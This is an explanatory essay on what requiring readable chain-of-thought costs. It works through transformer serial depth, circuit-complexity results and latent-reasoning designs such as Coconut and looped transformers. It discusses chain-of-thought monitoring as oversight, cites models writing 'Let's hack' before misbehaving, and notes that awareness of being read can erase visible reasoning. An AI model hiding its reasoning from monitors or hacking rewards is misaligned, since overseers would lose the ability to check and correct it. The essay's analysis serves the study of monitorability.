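# What readable reasoning costs when an AI model has to reason in writing anyway

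## Why models reason in writing, and what a readability rule asks of them

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They do much better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, and the leading models now do this routinely. People and other programs can read those steps, which gives developers a way to check what a model is doing. A readability rule is any requirement on a model's reasoning that is meant to let others follow it. Without such a rule, a model could write in shorthand, or not write at all, and might use less computation or perform better. Any loss depends on what the rule requires and on what the model would have done without it, and both are easier to see with an understanding of how a model computes.

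### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Software splits the user's question into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists then go through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each layer first mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, then transforms each list separately. The last layer's output is used to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one, often the most likely. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one new token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete.

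Developers fix the number of layers when they design a model. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, whether the question is the capital of France or a mathematics olympiad problem. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so their number limits how many steps can build on earlier steps in a single pass.

Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but four people could each add a pair, two could add the results, and one could add the last two numbers. That takes three rounds, so the serial depth is three. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper limits on the serial depth of one forward pass in Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest model, the limit is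 11,662 elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. One useful step of reasoning may take many of these operations.

### A four-step example

Solving ((7 + 5) × 3 − 4) ÷ 8 in the ordinary way takes four calculations: 7 + 5 = 12, 12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 4 = 32 and 32 ÷ 8 = 4. Each calculation after the first needs the result of the one before, so the serial depth is four. Suppose a small model has enough layers for two such calculations per pass, and each number is one token. If the model has to give the answer at once, it has only one pass, so it gets as far as 36 and has to guess the answer.

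If the model may write down intermediate results, it can use its first pass to compute 7 + 5 and write 12. The second pass starts again from the bottom layer, but the text now contains the 12, so the model only has to multiply by 3 to get 36. The next two passes produce 32 and then 4. Each pass does only one calculation. The intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and then draws on is called its chain of thought, or CoT.

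Printing the 12 makes it available to every layer of the model on the next pass. Later passes can also use the numbers computed for earlier tokens, but information inside a transformer only moves up through the layers. The lower layers therefore can't use a result that emerged near the top unless the model writes it into the text and takes it back in as input. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes the chain of thought as the model's working memory.

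Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of the point in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The number of layers limits how much serial computation a transformer can do without written steps. Writing steps raises that limit, and a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. The theoretical gains are modest when the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, according to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026).

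*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a transformer of reasonable width, however many layers it has, cannot directly evaluate every arithmetic expression once the expressions reach a certain length. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

An experiment in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) is similar to the worked example. The researchers trained a three-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Each written step replaced one part of the expression with its value, and the researchers varied how many steps the model learned to write. Accuracy rose with the number of steps. A model that wrote enough steps was more accurate than one that wrote few steps with help from an external search program.

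Full-sized language models show the same pattern. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the chain of thought to prompts that contained worked examples. That change alone raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 16% to 47%. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) sorted GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in them. Qwen-2.5-32B then answered them twice, once with room for little more than the answer and once with room to write out its reasoning.

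| Calculations in the problem | Number of problems | Correct, answering directly | Correct, writing steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Accuracy collapses at around four calculations when a model answers directly, but hardly changes when it writes out the steps. The gap remained when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, so memorised answers do not explain it. Each extra token also gives a transformer more computation, so the experiment cannot separate that benefit from the benefit of the text itself.

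The point where direct answers fail varies between models, and for the strongest it lies far beyond four calculations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better basic training and some design changes raise this limit. The example still shows the mechanism, but its numbers would have to be much larger for a current model.

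### Why anyone wants to read the reasoning

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which run code, browse the internet and work for long stretches without a person watching. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, actions and outputs. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes it more plainly as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to the primer, good monitoring can catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies.

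The observer is typically another advanced model, which reviews both a model's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports tests across 24 simulated environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that misbehave often write down what they are about to do; Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example.

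Readability is only one part of monitorability, though it is the part that rules about reasoning can most directly require. A chain of thought can be in perfect English and still leave out what matters, and a monitor may be too weak to understand what it reads.

### Three readability rules

People who want readable reasoning may be asking for quite different things:

- (a) Whatever the model writes, others must be able to read.
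- (b) The model must write out its reasoning, even where it could answer at once.
- (c) The model's design may not move much of the reasoning out of sight.

An easy question shows the difference between requiring written text to be readable and requiring reasoning to appear in writing. Suppose a user asks for 7 + 5. Under the first rule, a model can just print 12. The rule adds no work because there is no written reasoning to make readable. Under the second, the model has to explain the addition even though it didn't need to, and the user pays for the explanation.

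Kurtulush's results suggest that the extra text can bring little benefit. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B got 90.5% right whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. The high score may partly reflect questions that were in the model's training data, but either way a user would have gained nothing from the additional text. Requiring reasoning can even do harm. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the same model's score fell from 74.4% to 45.7% when it had to reason before writing the program. Kurtulush doesn't explain that drop, and in the two larger tests of the same kind, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B both wrote better programs after reasoning.

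Rule (c) applies to how developers design a model and doesn't directly affect any one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid designs that let a model carry out long computations internally, so that its chain of thought remains informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed the milder measure of having companies work with outside evaluators to report how much serial computation their most capable models can do between readable tokens. This would only require companies to disclose the amount, but limiting it would need the same measurement.

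### What the cost is counted in, and against what

The most obvious way a readability rule can do harm is by making the model get fewer answers right. It may also make the model use more tokens, which costs money because each token takes a forward pass to produce. The amounts can be large. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that reasoning models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. Because a model must finish each token before starting the next, a longer chain of thought also means a longer wait, even for a customer to whom the money is trivial. Finally, if rule (c) keeps a developer from building a more efficient kind of model, the loss affects every question that model would have answered, though it appears on no bill.

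OpenAI compared models of different sizes and found that a small model that reasons at length can be nearly as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing and slight loss of capability a monitorability tax. The comparison left out waiting time, although a small model that writes much more may well keep the user waiting longer.

These amounts are meaningful only when compared with an alternative. One alternative is to answer directly. Another is compressed reasoning, which is written reasoning shortened by dropping words, steps or grammar. The third is latent reasoning, which is multi-step computation carried out in the model's internal numbers instead of in text. In one latent design that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the model feeds the last layer's output, a list of numbers, directly back into the first layer without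 converting it to a token. Another latent design, the looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before producing each token.

The arithmetic problem shows that how much extra text readable reasoning requires depends on what it is compared with. A readable solution might be: "Add 7 and 5 to get 12. Multiply by 3 to get 36. Subtract 4 to get 32. Divide by 8 to get 4." That is 24 words and numbers. For a model that can find the answer in one pass, 23 of them are extra. The small model in the example can't do that, so answering directly is not a useful alternative for it.

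Compressed reasoning would be "12, 36, 32, 4", which saves 20 of the 24. Anyone with the problem in front of them can still follow those four numbers, so the shorthand is almost as readable here. A latent version that needed four passes would save about the same 20 but hide all the intermediate results. It would improve on the shorthand only if it did more in each pass.

Written reasoning is necessary when a model cannot reach the answer often enough without it. Answering directly is then not a workable alternative, so the disadvantage of readability is whatever the model loses by reasoning in plain sentences instead of shorthand or hidden computation. Some researchers conclude that this loss must be small on hard tasks.

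## The case that readability costs little when the reasoning must be written anyway

The view that readable reasoning is cheap on hard tasks rests on how transformers compute and on how developers train them. Four premises lead to it:

1. Hard tasks need more serial steps than one forward pass can hold.
2. In a transformer, the steps that do not fit into one pass have to go through written tokens.
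3. Models that learned from human text write those tokens in human language.
4. A rule that the tokens must be readable therefore forbids almost nothing that the model would have done.

If all four hold, requiring whatever the model writes to be readable, rule (a), has almost no downside on hard tasks. Requiring the model to write out its reasoning, rule (b), adds no downside on those tasks, because the model had to write it out anyway.

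The first three premises come from Korbak and colleagues, though their paper is about monitoring and does not estimate what a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable. They argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, because information moves through its layers in only one direction, and that by default people can understand what it writes. They call this combination the externalised reasoning property.

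The claim that written reasoning is readable by default is weaker. Korbak and colleagues attribute this readability to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text and so picks up the habit of using words as people do. They accept that a model could give its tokens meanings that nobody else can decode, and further training may gradually erase the habit of ordinary usage.

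### Needing to write and tending to write

Models also write out reasoning they don't need, so Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. A model that explains 7 + 5 before printing 12 shows only the propensity. Developers have caught models planning misbehaviour in their chains of thought, but Korbak and colleagues can't tell in how many of those cases the model needed to write out its reasoning. The difference matters because the propensity is easy to lose. A penalty on long reasoning during training could remove it, and so could a model's awareness that someone is reading.

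The four premises rely only on the model's need to reason in writing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Emmons and colleagues (2025) the related claim that a chain of thought becomes monitorable when the model needs it, and reports new experiments that count against that claim.

### The cost as a formula

Let V(m) be the net value of solving a task by method m. It equals the value of a correct answer times the chance of getting one, minus the price of the computation and the waiting. A readability rule permits some methods and forbids others. Its cost on that task is

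C = (highest V among all methods) − (highest V among permitted methods)

C is never negative, because the permitted methods are a subset of all methods. It is zero whenever the best method is permitted. The table shows C for two tasks, using invented figures. A token costs 0.001 cents, waiting is free, and the shorthand is too terse for anyone else to follow.

| Task | Method | Value of a correct answer | Chance of being correct | Tokens | Net value |
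|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Direct answer | 100 cents | 5% | 10 | 4.99 cents |
| Hard | Unreadable shorthand | 100 cents | 90% | 1,000 | 89.00 cents |
| Hard | Readable steps | 100 cents | 90% | 2,000 | 88.00 cents |
| Easy | Direct answer | 2 cents | 95% | 10 | 1.89 cents |
| Easy | Readable steps | 2 cents | 95% | 500 | 1.40 cents |

On the hard task, rule (a) forbids the shorthand and costs 1 cent, about 1% of the best net value. On the easy task, rule (a) costs nothing, but rule (b) forbids the direct answer and costs 0.49 cents, a quarter of what the answer was worth. This is the pattern we would expect if the argument is right.

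The pattern doesn't hold for all figures. If writing in plain sentences lowered the chance of success on the hard task from 90% to 80%, the rule would cost 11 cents. If the shorthand took 20,000 tokens and the readable version 40,000, the same ratio as before, the rule would cost 20 cents. When a task requires written reasoning, answering directly is no longer a serious alternative, but the best unreadable steps could still outperform readable ones by any margin. If someone can make the best forbidden method readable by adding k tokens, without losing accuracy, then C is at most the price of those k tokens.

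The formula also reveals a gap in premise 4. The premise concerns what the model would have done, but the cost depends on the best that anyone could have made it do. A model that already writes ordinary English doesn't change when a rule requires English. Another model, trained to write shorthand, might have solved the same task with half the tokens, and that saving is part of the cost. The argument must therefore also assume that no much better method is available to the developers.

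### What a single pass cannot do

Theorists study the first premise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means that the longest path from an input to the output stays within a fixed limit, however long the input is. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

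A transformer that writes no steps can solve only problems in TC0, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The result assumes that the number of digits in the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Researchers prove it by replacing each layer with a small circuit, using majority gates to average over tokens, so a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

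TC0 is a large class that includes even the multiplication of two long numbers. The problems that theorists expect to lie outside it have steps that seem hard to do in parallel. Examples are following a machine with a fixed set of internal states through a long input, and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links.

How far written steps extend this range depends on how many the model writes. Most of the results listed below come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). In the list, n is the length of the input.

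| Steps the model may write | What it can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed set of states can decide |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of n. The rows from n upwards assume idealised attention and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation, a standard component. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for polynomially many passes is probably impractical.

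In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one move. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all past moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then. Simulating t moves therefore takes t written tokens.

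The second row shows that a short chain doesn't help, which is surprising. Li and colleagues explain that there are only polynomially many possible chains of about log n tokens, so a circuit of constant depth can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it. There are too many possible longer chains to check this way.

### Following a long shuffle

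For example, a model might get five cards in the order A B C D E, along with a list of shuffles, and have to give the final order. The shuffle 2 3 1 4 5 moves the second card to first place, the third to second, and the first to third, and leaves the last two where they are. The model writes down the new order after each shuffle.

| Shuffle | Order that the model writes |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
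| 2 3 1 4 5 | B C A D E |
| 2 1 3 5 4 | C B A E D |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | D C B A E |
| 1 3 2 5 4 | D B C E A |

Each line depends only on the line above it and on one shuffle, so the work per line stays the same no matter how long the list is. For 1,000 shuffles, the model writes 1,000 short lines. It can't shorten the work by counting how often each shuffle occurs, because the order matters. If the first two shuffles were swapped, the cards would be in the order A C B E D after the second shuffle instead of C B A E D.

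Mathematicians call such rearrangements permutations and call doing them one after another composition. Composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class that contains TC0. NC1 allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, built from gates with at most two inputs. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the card problem in one pass for lists of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, but most theorists expect them to differ. Li and colleagues proved that, if they do differ, the transformer can't solve the problem in a single pass but can solve it by writing a number of steps proportional to the length of the list.

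They also trained small transformers on this problem in three ways. One group learned to give only the answer. A second learned to write the running order before answering. The third had to predict the running order at each point while reading the list, but never got its own predictions back as input. Only the second group did well. Accuracy in the other two mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one card out of five. Since the third group learned from the same intermediate results, the second group's advantage must have come from reading them back.

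Neither the theorem nor the experiment shows how many shuffles a large model can combine in a single pass. Shuffles can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs again, and ten such rounds are enough for 1,000 shuffles. A model that managed one round per layer would need only ten layers, and Qwen-2.5-32B has 64. The theorem guarantees that a model of any fixed depth has a limit, but that limit could be far beyond the length of any list a user would supply. Only measurement can show whether a particular model can do a particular hard task in a single pass.

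### How few steps would do

So far the theory shows how many steps are enough. To judge how much extra writing readability requires, it is just as important to know whether fewer would do, since a shorthand that skipped most of the steps could be much shorter.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum lengths for the chains of thought needed to solve several problems, without assuming any unproved conjecture. The simplest problem is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The obvious chain of thought writes the answer so far, "odd" or "even", after each symbol. No chain can do fundamentally better, because its length must grow in proportion to the length of the string. The chain must also grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for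 multiplying numbers, finding a median and deciding whether a route exists in a network.

The proof concerns transformers with hard attention, in which each attention head fetches information from a single token. Part of the input can be fixed so that it draws every head's attention. Each token of the chain then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. If the chain is too short, also fixing the symbols its tokens depend on determines the whole chain and the answer, while many input symbols are still free. But changing any one of those free symbols changes the parity, so the answer would be wrong for some inputs, and a correct chain must be longer.

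Real models use soft attention, which averages over many tokens, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Parity is in TC0, and some versions of the soft-attention transformer can compute it in one pass, but training seldom finds that solution for long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to every symbol affecting the answer, which requires very finely tuned weights. So a model may need to reason in writing either because no single pass could solve the problem or because training doesn't teach it to solve the problem in one pass.

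Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 symbols and left out some of the running answers. The models still succeeded when the chain contained every second or third step, but failed when it was much sparser. Chains of meaningless dots helped much less, even when they were much longer than the string. For parity, a shorthand could therefore drop about two steps in three and abbreviate the rest, but it couldn't reduce 500 steps to five. This partly supports the argument, because it limits how many tokens an unreadable alternative could save. Saving two thirds would still matter to anyone who pays by the token.

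The minimum length of the written reasoning also depends on the model's design. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) compares standard transformers with hybrids that combine attention with a recurrent component, which carries a running state from token to token. It proves that the hybrids need fewer written steps on some problems.

### Whether the assumptions still stand

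AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ is worth checking. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as unknown whether TC0 is smaller than even the much larger class P. Two months earlier, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reported that researchers lack strong lower bounds for TC0, even for threshold circuits of depth three.

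In October an OpenAI system refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how much computation certain problems require. Hundreds of papers had relied on it, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, so even a widely trusted assumption in this field can be false. The other results were what theorists expected. Anthropic's model Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. An OpenAI paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication also contained a result that the company had not announced, about checking whether all items in a list are different. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) describes it as the first proof that such a task needs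 a general circuit whose size grows faster than the input.

The last result does not bear on the question about transformers, although it sounds closest to it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Showing that a problem lies outside TC0 requires proving that constant-depth circuits for it need more than polynomially many gates, and n(log n)^a is far below that. The task also belongs to TC0, since a shallow circuit can compare all pairs of items at once. No result reported by early December 2026 settles whether TC0 equals NC1.

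If the two classes turned out to be equal, the argument would still have other support. Li and colleagues have a second theorem, for transformers whose internal numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do on real hardware. A single pass of such a model can't use the full power of majority gates, and mathematicians have already proved that it can't solve the card problem. The minimum lengths for hard attention and researchers' observations of trained models would still hold too.

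### Serial steps without words

None of these theorems requires the reasoning steps to be in words. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the chain of thought is a string of 0s and 1s, each giving the output of one gate in a circuit. Someone with the circuit diagram could check the string, but it isn't readable. The theory therefore supports the first premise and, for ordinary transformers, the second. It doesn't support the third premise, that models write in human language, which depends entirely on training.

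The second premise also fails for other designs. A looped transformer gains serial depth by repeating its layers, without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. With about log n rounds, they can do more than a chain of thought of that length. In the card example, a looped model could combine all neighbouring pairs of shuffles at once in each round, so 1,000 shuffles would take about ten rounds instead of 1,000 written lines.

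In terms of the formula, such a design adds a candidate to the set of all methods, and it may be better than any method that reasons in writing. Rule (a) allows a looped model that writes nothing, because it produces no unreadable text. The rule still reduces performance very little, but the people who asked for it no longer have any reasoning to read. To keep the reasoning visible, they would need rule (c), which limits hidden computation, and they would lose whatever performance the looped model would have gained. Readable reasoning therefore sacrifices little performance on hard tasks only as long as hidden computation has no large advantage over text.

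A loop may have no advantage over written reasoning, or may at least have to make up for a handicap in training. When a model learns from a worked solution, the whole text is available from the start, so the model can predict every token in the same pass, each from the correct tokens before it, and all the errors can be corrected together. Li and colleagues trained their models on the card problem in this way. Learning from a chain of 1,000 steps then takes no more rounds of computation than learning from a chain of ten, although each round takes more work. A loop's rounds must run one after another even during training, because each starts from the output of the one before.

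A second advantage of text is that people have already written an enormous number of solutions, proofs and explanations. Pretraining includes many of these, so a model has learned from them before anyone trains it to reason. Nobody has a comparable collection of good internal states for a looped model to imitate, so a developer who abandons text has to make up for the lost head start with more training or a better design.

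The handicap is greatest when a model learns from existing solutions. Reasoning models also learn by reinforcement, in which they attempt problems themselves and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model must first generate these attempts token by token, so the text is slow to produce too, although the software can still process each finished attempt in parallel.

Shorthand largely shares both advantages. "12, 36, 32, 4" is also text, so a model can learn from it in parallel, and a model trained on human notes and calculations has already seen many similar lines. Training costs may explain why developers have kept to written reasoning, but they give no reason to expect full sentences.

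## The case that readable text is an expensive way to compute

Researchers who work on latent reasoning agree that hard problems take many serial steps, but they see this as a reason not to write each step as text, because a model that takes thousands of steps repeats any waste in a step thousands of times. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, a latent design that feeds the last layer's output back into the first layer instead of turning it into a token. They call that output, which is a vector (a list of numbers), a continuous thought. The model produces text only for its answer.

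In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, Arike (2025) lists six arguments for expecting companies to adopt such designs and seven against, without taking a side. "Neuralese" is a nickname for long reasoning in internal states that nobody can read.

### How much a token can carry

Arike first argues that text loses information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A single number inside the model takes up about as many bits, and the vector that produced the token contains thousands of these numbers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each for a vector, or 40,960 bits, which is about 2,700 times as many.

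This ratio compares what a token and a vector could hold, but a model can't use most of a vector's capacity. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula. A vector holds d × log₂ B bits, where d is the number of coordinates the model effectively uses and B is the number of values it can distinguish in each. If a model used 200 coordinates with four distinguishable values each, a vector would hold 400 bits, as much as 24 tokens.

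Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of a vector's capacity is usable. They placed one adjustable vector in front of a text and tuned it until an otherwise unchanged model could reproduce the text. In Llama-3.2-1B, a vector can in theory hold 32,768 bits. The tuned vectors conveyed about 2,100, or 6%. That was still enough to reproduce passages of 512 tokens, because English is so predictable that each token adds only a few bits.

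But Kuratov and colleagues had to search for a separate vector for every passage, while a reasoning model has to produce its vector in one pass. Programs that compress text in one pass rarely fit more than ten tokens into a vector without loss, so ten is a better guide to the practical advantage than 2,700.

Later passes can also read the numbers stored for earlier tokens, so a token only has to carry what the lower layers need from the upper ones, which may be very little. Five cards can be in 120 orders, so the current order in the shuffling problem takes less than 7 bits. If the model had one token for each order, a single token could carry everything it needs to pass on, and a wider channel wouldn't help.

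Arike mentions a similar reply, that tokens may already mark the distinctions that matter. Arike counters it with a point paraphrased from the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use vectors consisted of "tokens that represent mouth noises".

When a reasoning step has to pass on more information than one token can hold, a model can write several tokens. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states that the information a written step can convey grows in proportion to its number of tokens. The limited capacity of each token therefore doesn't stop a model from reasoning in text, but it can make the text longer.

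### Words that add nothing to the calculation

Hao and colleagues argue that most words in a chain of thought are there for fluency. In "Add 7 and 5 to get 12", only the 12 is new. A few tokens require difficult planning, yet a standard model spends nearly the same computation on every token. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which the regions that process language stayed largely inactive while people reasoned.

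Even the extra words can help the model compute. When a model writes "to", it runs a full forward pass, and it can use that pass to prepare the number that comes next. Hao and colleagues themselves cite work in which meaningless dots helped models with problems that split into parallel parts, although dots don't add serial depth as real reasoning steps do.

Some redundancy also helps the model read its own notes. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) examines the memory an AI agent keeps as text. Measured in bits, all the information could have fit in 7 to 17 tokens, but the shortest plain-language version that a model could read reliably took about 20 tokens per item. A compact code took about 10.5, but the model made more mistakes reading it.

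A model can leave out superfluous words and still reason in text, as in "12, 36, 32, 4". The argument from grammar therefore supports using shorthand, but not hiding the reasoning.

### One word, one branch

Before a model writes a word, its last layer may give several words similarly high probabilities. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that choosing one discards the rest. If the words represent different ways to continue, the choice commits the model to one of them.

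Hao and colleagues illustrate this with a logic puzzle about invented categories. The model has to find a chain of rules from a character called Alex to the right category, and four rules lead from Alex to lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. A model that reasoned in text reached a dead end and made up a rule to get out. The researchers made Coconut switch to words after one or two continuous thoughts, to see what probability it gave each option. After one, it gave lempus the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which is reached through grimpus, and went on to solve the puzzle. A model that had written "lempus" would have had to backtrack. Hao and colleagues found that models judge a branch more accurately near its end, so postponing the choice helps.

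Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a vector can represent many branches of a search at once. Their problem is to find which of two places someone can reach by following one-way links. For example, if the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, C→F, E→G and H→I, the task is to find which of G and I can be reached from A.

In the proof, every place has its own direction in the vector, so the model can add places together and later tell them apart. If S is the set of places within c links of the start, continuous thought number c is

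(1/√|S|) × (the sum of the vectors for all places in S),

where |S| is the number of places in the set. This sum is called a superposition.

| Continuous thought | Places it contains | Weight of each place |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1.00 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 0.38 |

Two layers are enough to compute each row from the one above. The first layer copies the two ends of every link into that link's position. The second layer finds every link that starts from a place already in the current thought and adds the place where that link ends. A filter then removes entries with small weights and makes the remaining weights equal. After three thoughts, G has a weight of 0.38 and I has none, so the answer is G.

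A model that writes one place at a time also needs only three steps (C, E, G) if it guesses right at every fork, but with wrong guesses it may take six (B, D, C, F, E, G).

The number of continuous thoughts needed is generally about the network's diameter, which is the largest number of links separating a place from any other it can reach. The best method known for a fixed-depth transformer that writes text takes on the order of n² steps for n places. For a network of 1,000 places with a diameter of ten, a model would need about ten continuous thoughts, or on the order of a million tokens if it reasoned in text.

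Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that text needs n² steps, so the gap may be much smaller. A list of every place reached has fewer than n entries, so 999 tokens would be enough for 1,000 places if the model could find each new place in one pass. Some gap probably remains, since Amiri and colleagues proved that, with hard attention, the text must grow with the size of the network. But continuous thoughts lose their advantage if the 1,000 places form a single line, because they then also have to go through the places one by one.

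The construction has two other drawbacks. The vector's dimension must grow in proportion to the vocabulary so that every place has its own direction. And the last thought contains G but not the route to G, so a user who wants the route needs more computation.

It is less clear whether trained models work this way. Zhu and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a two-layer model they trained from scratch, and *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains mathematically how training can produce it in a simplified two-layer model. But *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that ordinary language models given a blend of several tokens settle on one reading within the first few layers. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues altered Coconut's continuous thoughts and found that this had little effect on its answers. They concluded that the thoughts were mostly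 placeholders and that the model relied on shortcuts in the data.

A control experiment by Hao and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On the logic puzzles, Coconut got 97.0% right, and a model that reasoned in text got 77.5%. A third model, which went through Coconut's training schedule but had no continuous thoughts, got 95.5%. Most of the gain over text on these puzzles therefore seems to come from the training rather than from keeping branches open.

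### All the steps, or only the longest chain

Search is one case of a more general difference. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* proves that a transformer reasoning in text can evaluate a calculation in a number of steps proportional to the total number of operations, while latent reasoning can do it in a number of rounds proportional to the longest chain of dependent operations. Adding eight numbers takes seven operations, but the longest chain is three if the numbers are added in pairs. The latent model must be large enough, however, to perform all of a round's operations at once.

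The paper also compares the two methods when both are limited to the same small number of steps. TC^k is the class of problems solvable by circuits like those of TC0 but with depth that can grow with (log n)^k. Latent reasoning with about (log n)^k rounds can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while text with the same number of steps stays within TC^(k−1), one class lower. The proof divides the text into blocks of log n steps and uses the result that each block adds at most constant depth. For an input of length 1,000, log n is about 10, so, leaving constants aside, 100 written steps can do no more than 10 latent rounds. Text is strictly weaker only if the classes differ, which theorists expect but have not proved.

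Small trained models showed the same pattern. On a shuffling problem of size 64, a looped transformer succeeded with six rounds, while a model that wrote text failed with 16 steps and succeeded with 32.

A round of a loop takes far more arithmetic than a step of text. To write a token, a model processes only that token and looks up stored numbers for the earlier ones, while a looped transformer recomputes the whole sequence in every round. The paper still treats the two as comparable because they take about the same time. This is because a chip that writes text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The theorems are therefore more useful for comparing how long the two methods take than how much they compute.

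Reasoning in text is slow. At 100 tokens per second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds. Coconut's continuous thoughts are also generated one after another, and each takes a full forward pass through the model, so Coconut saves time only if it needs fewer thoughts than a text model needs tokens.

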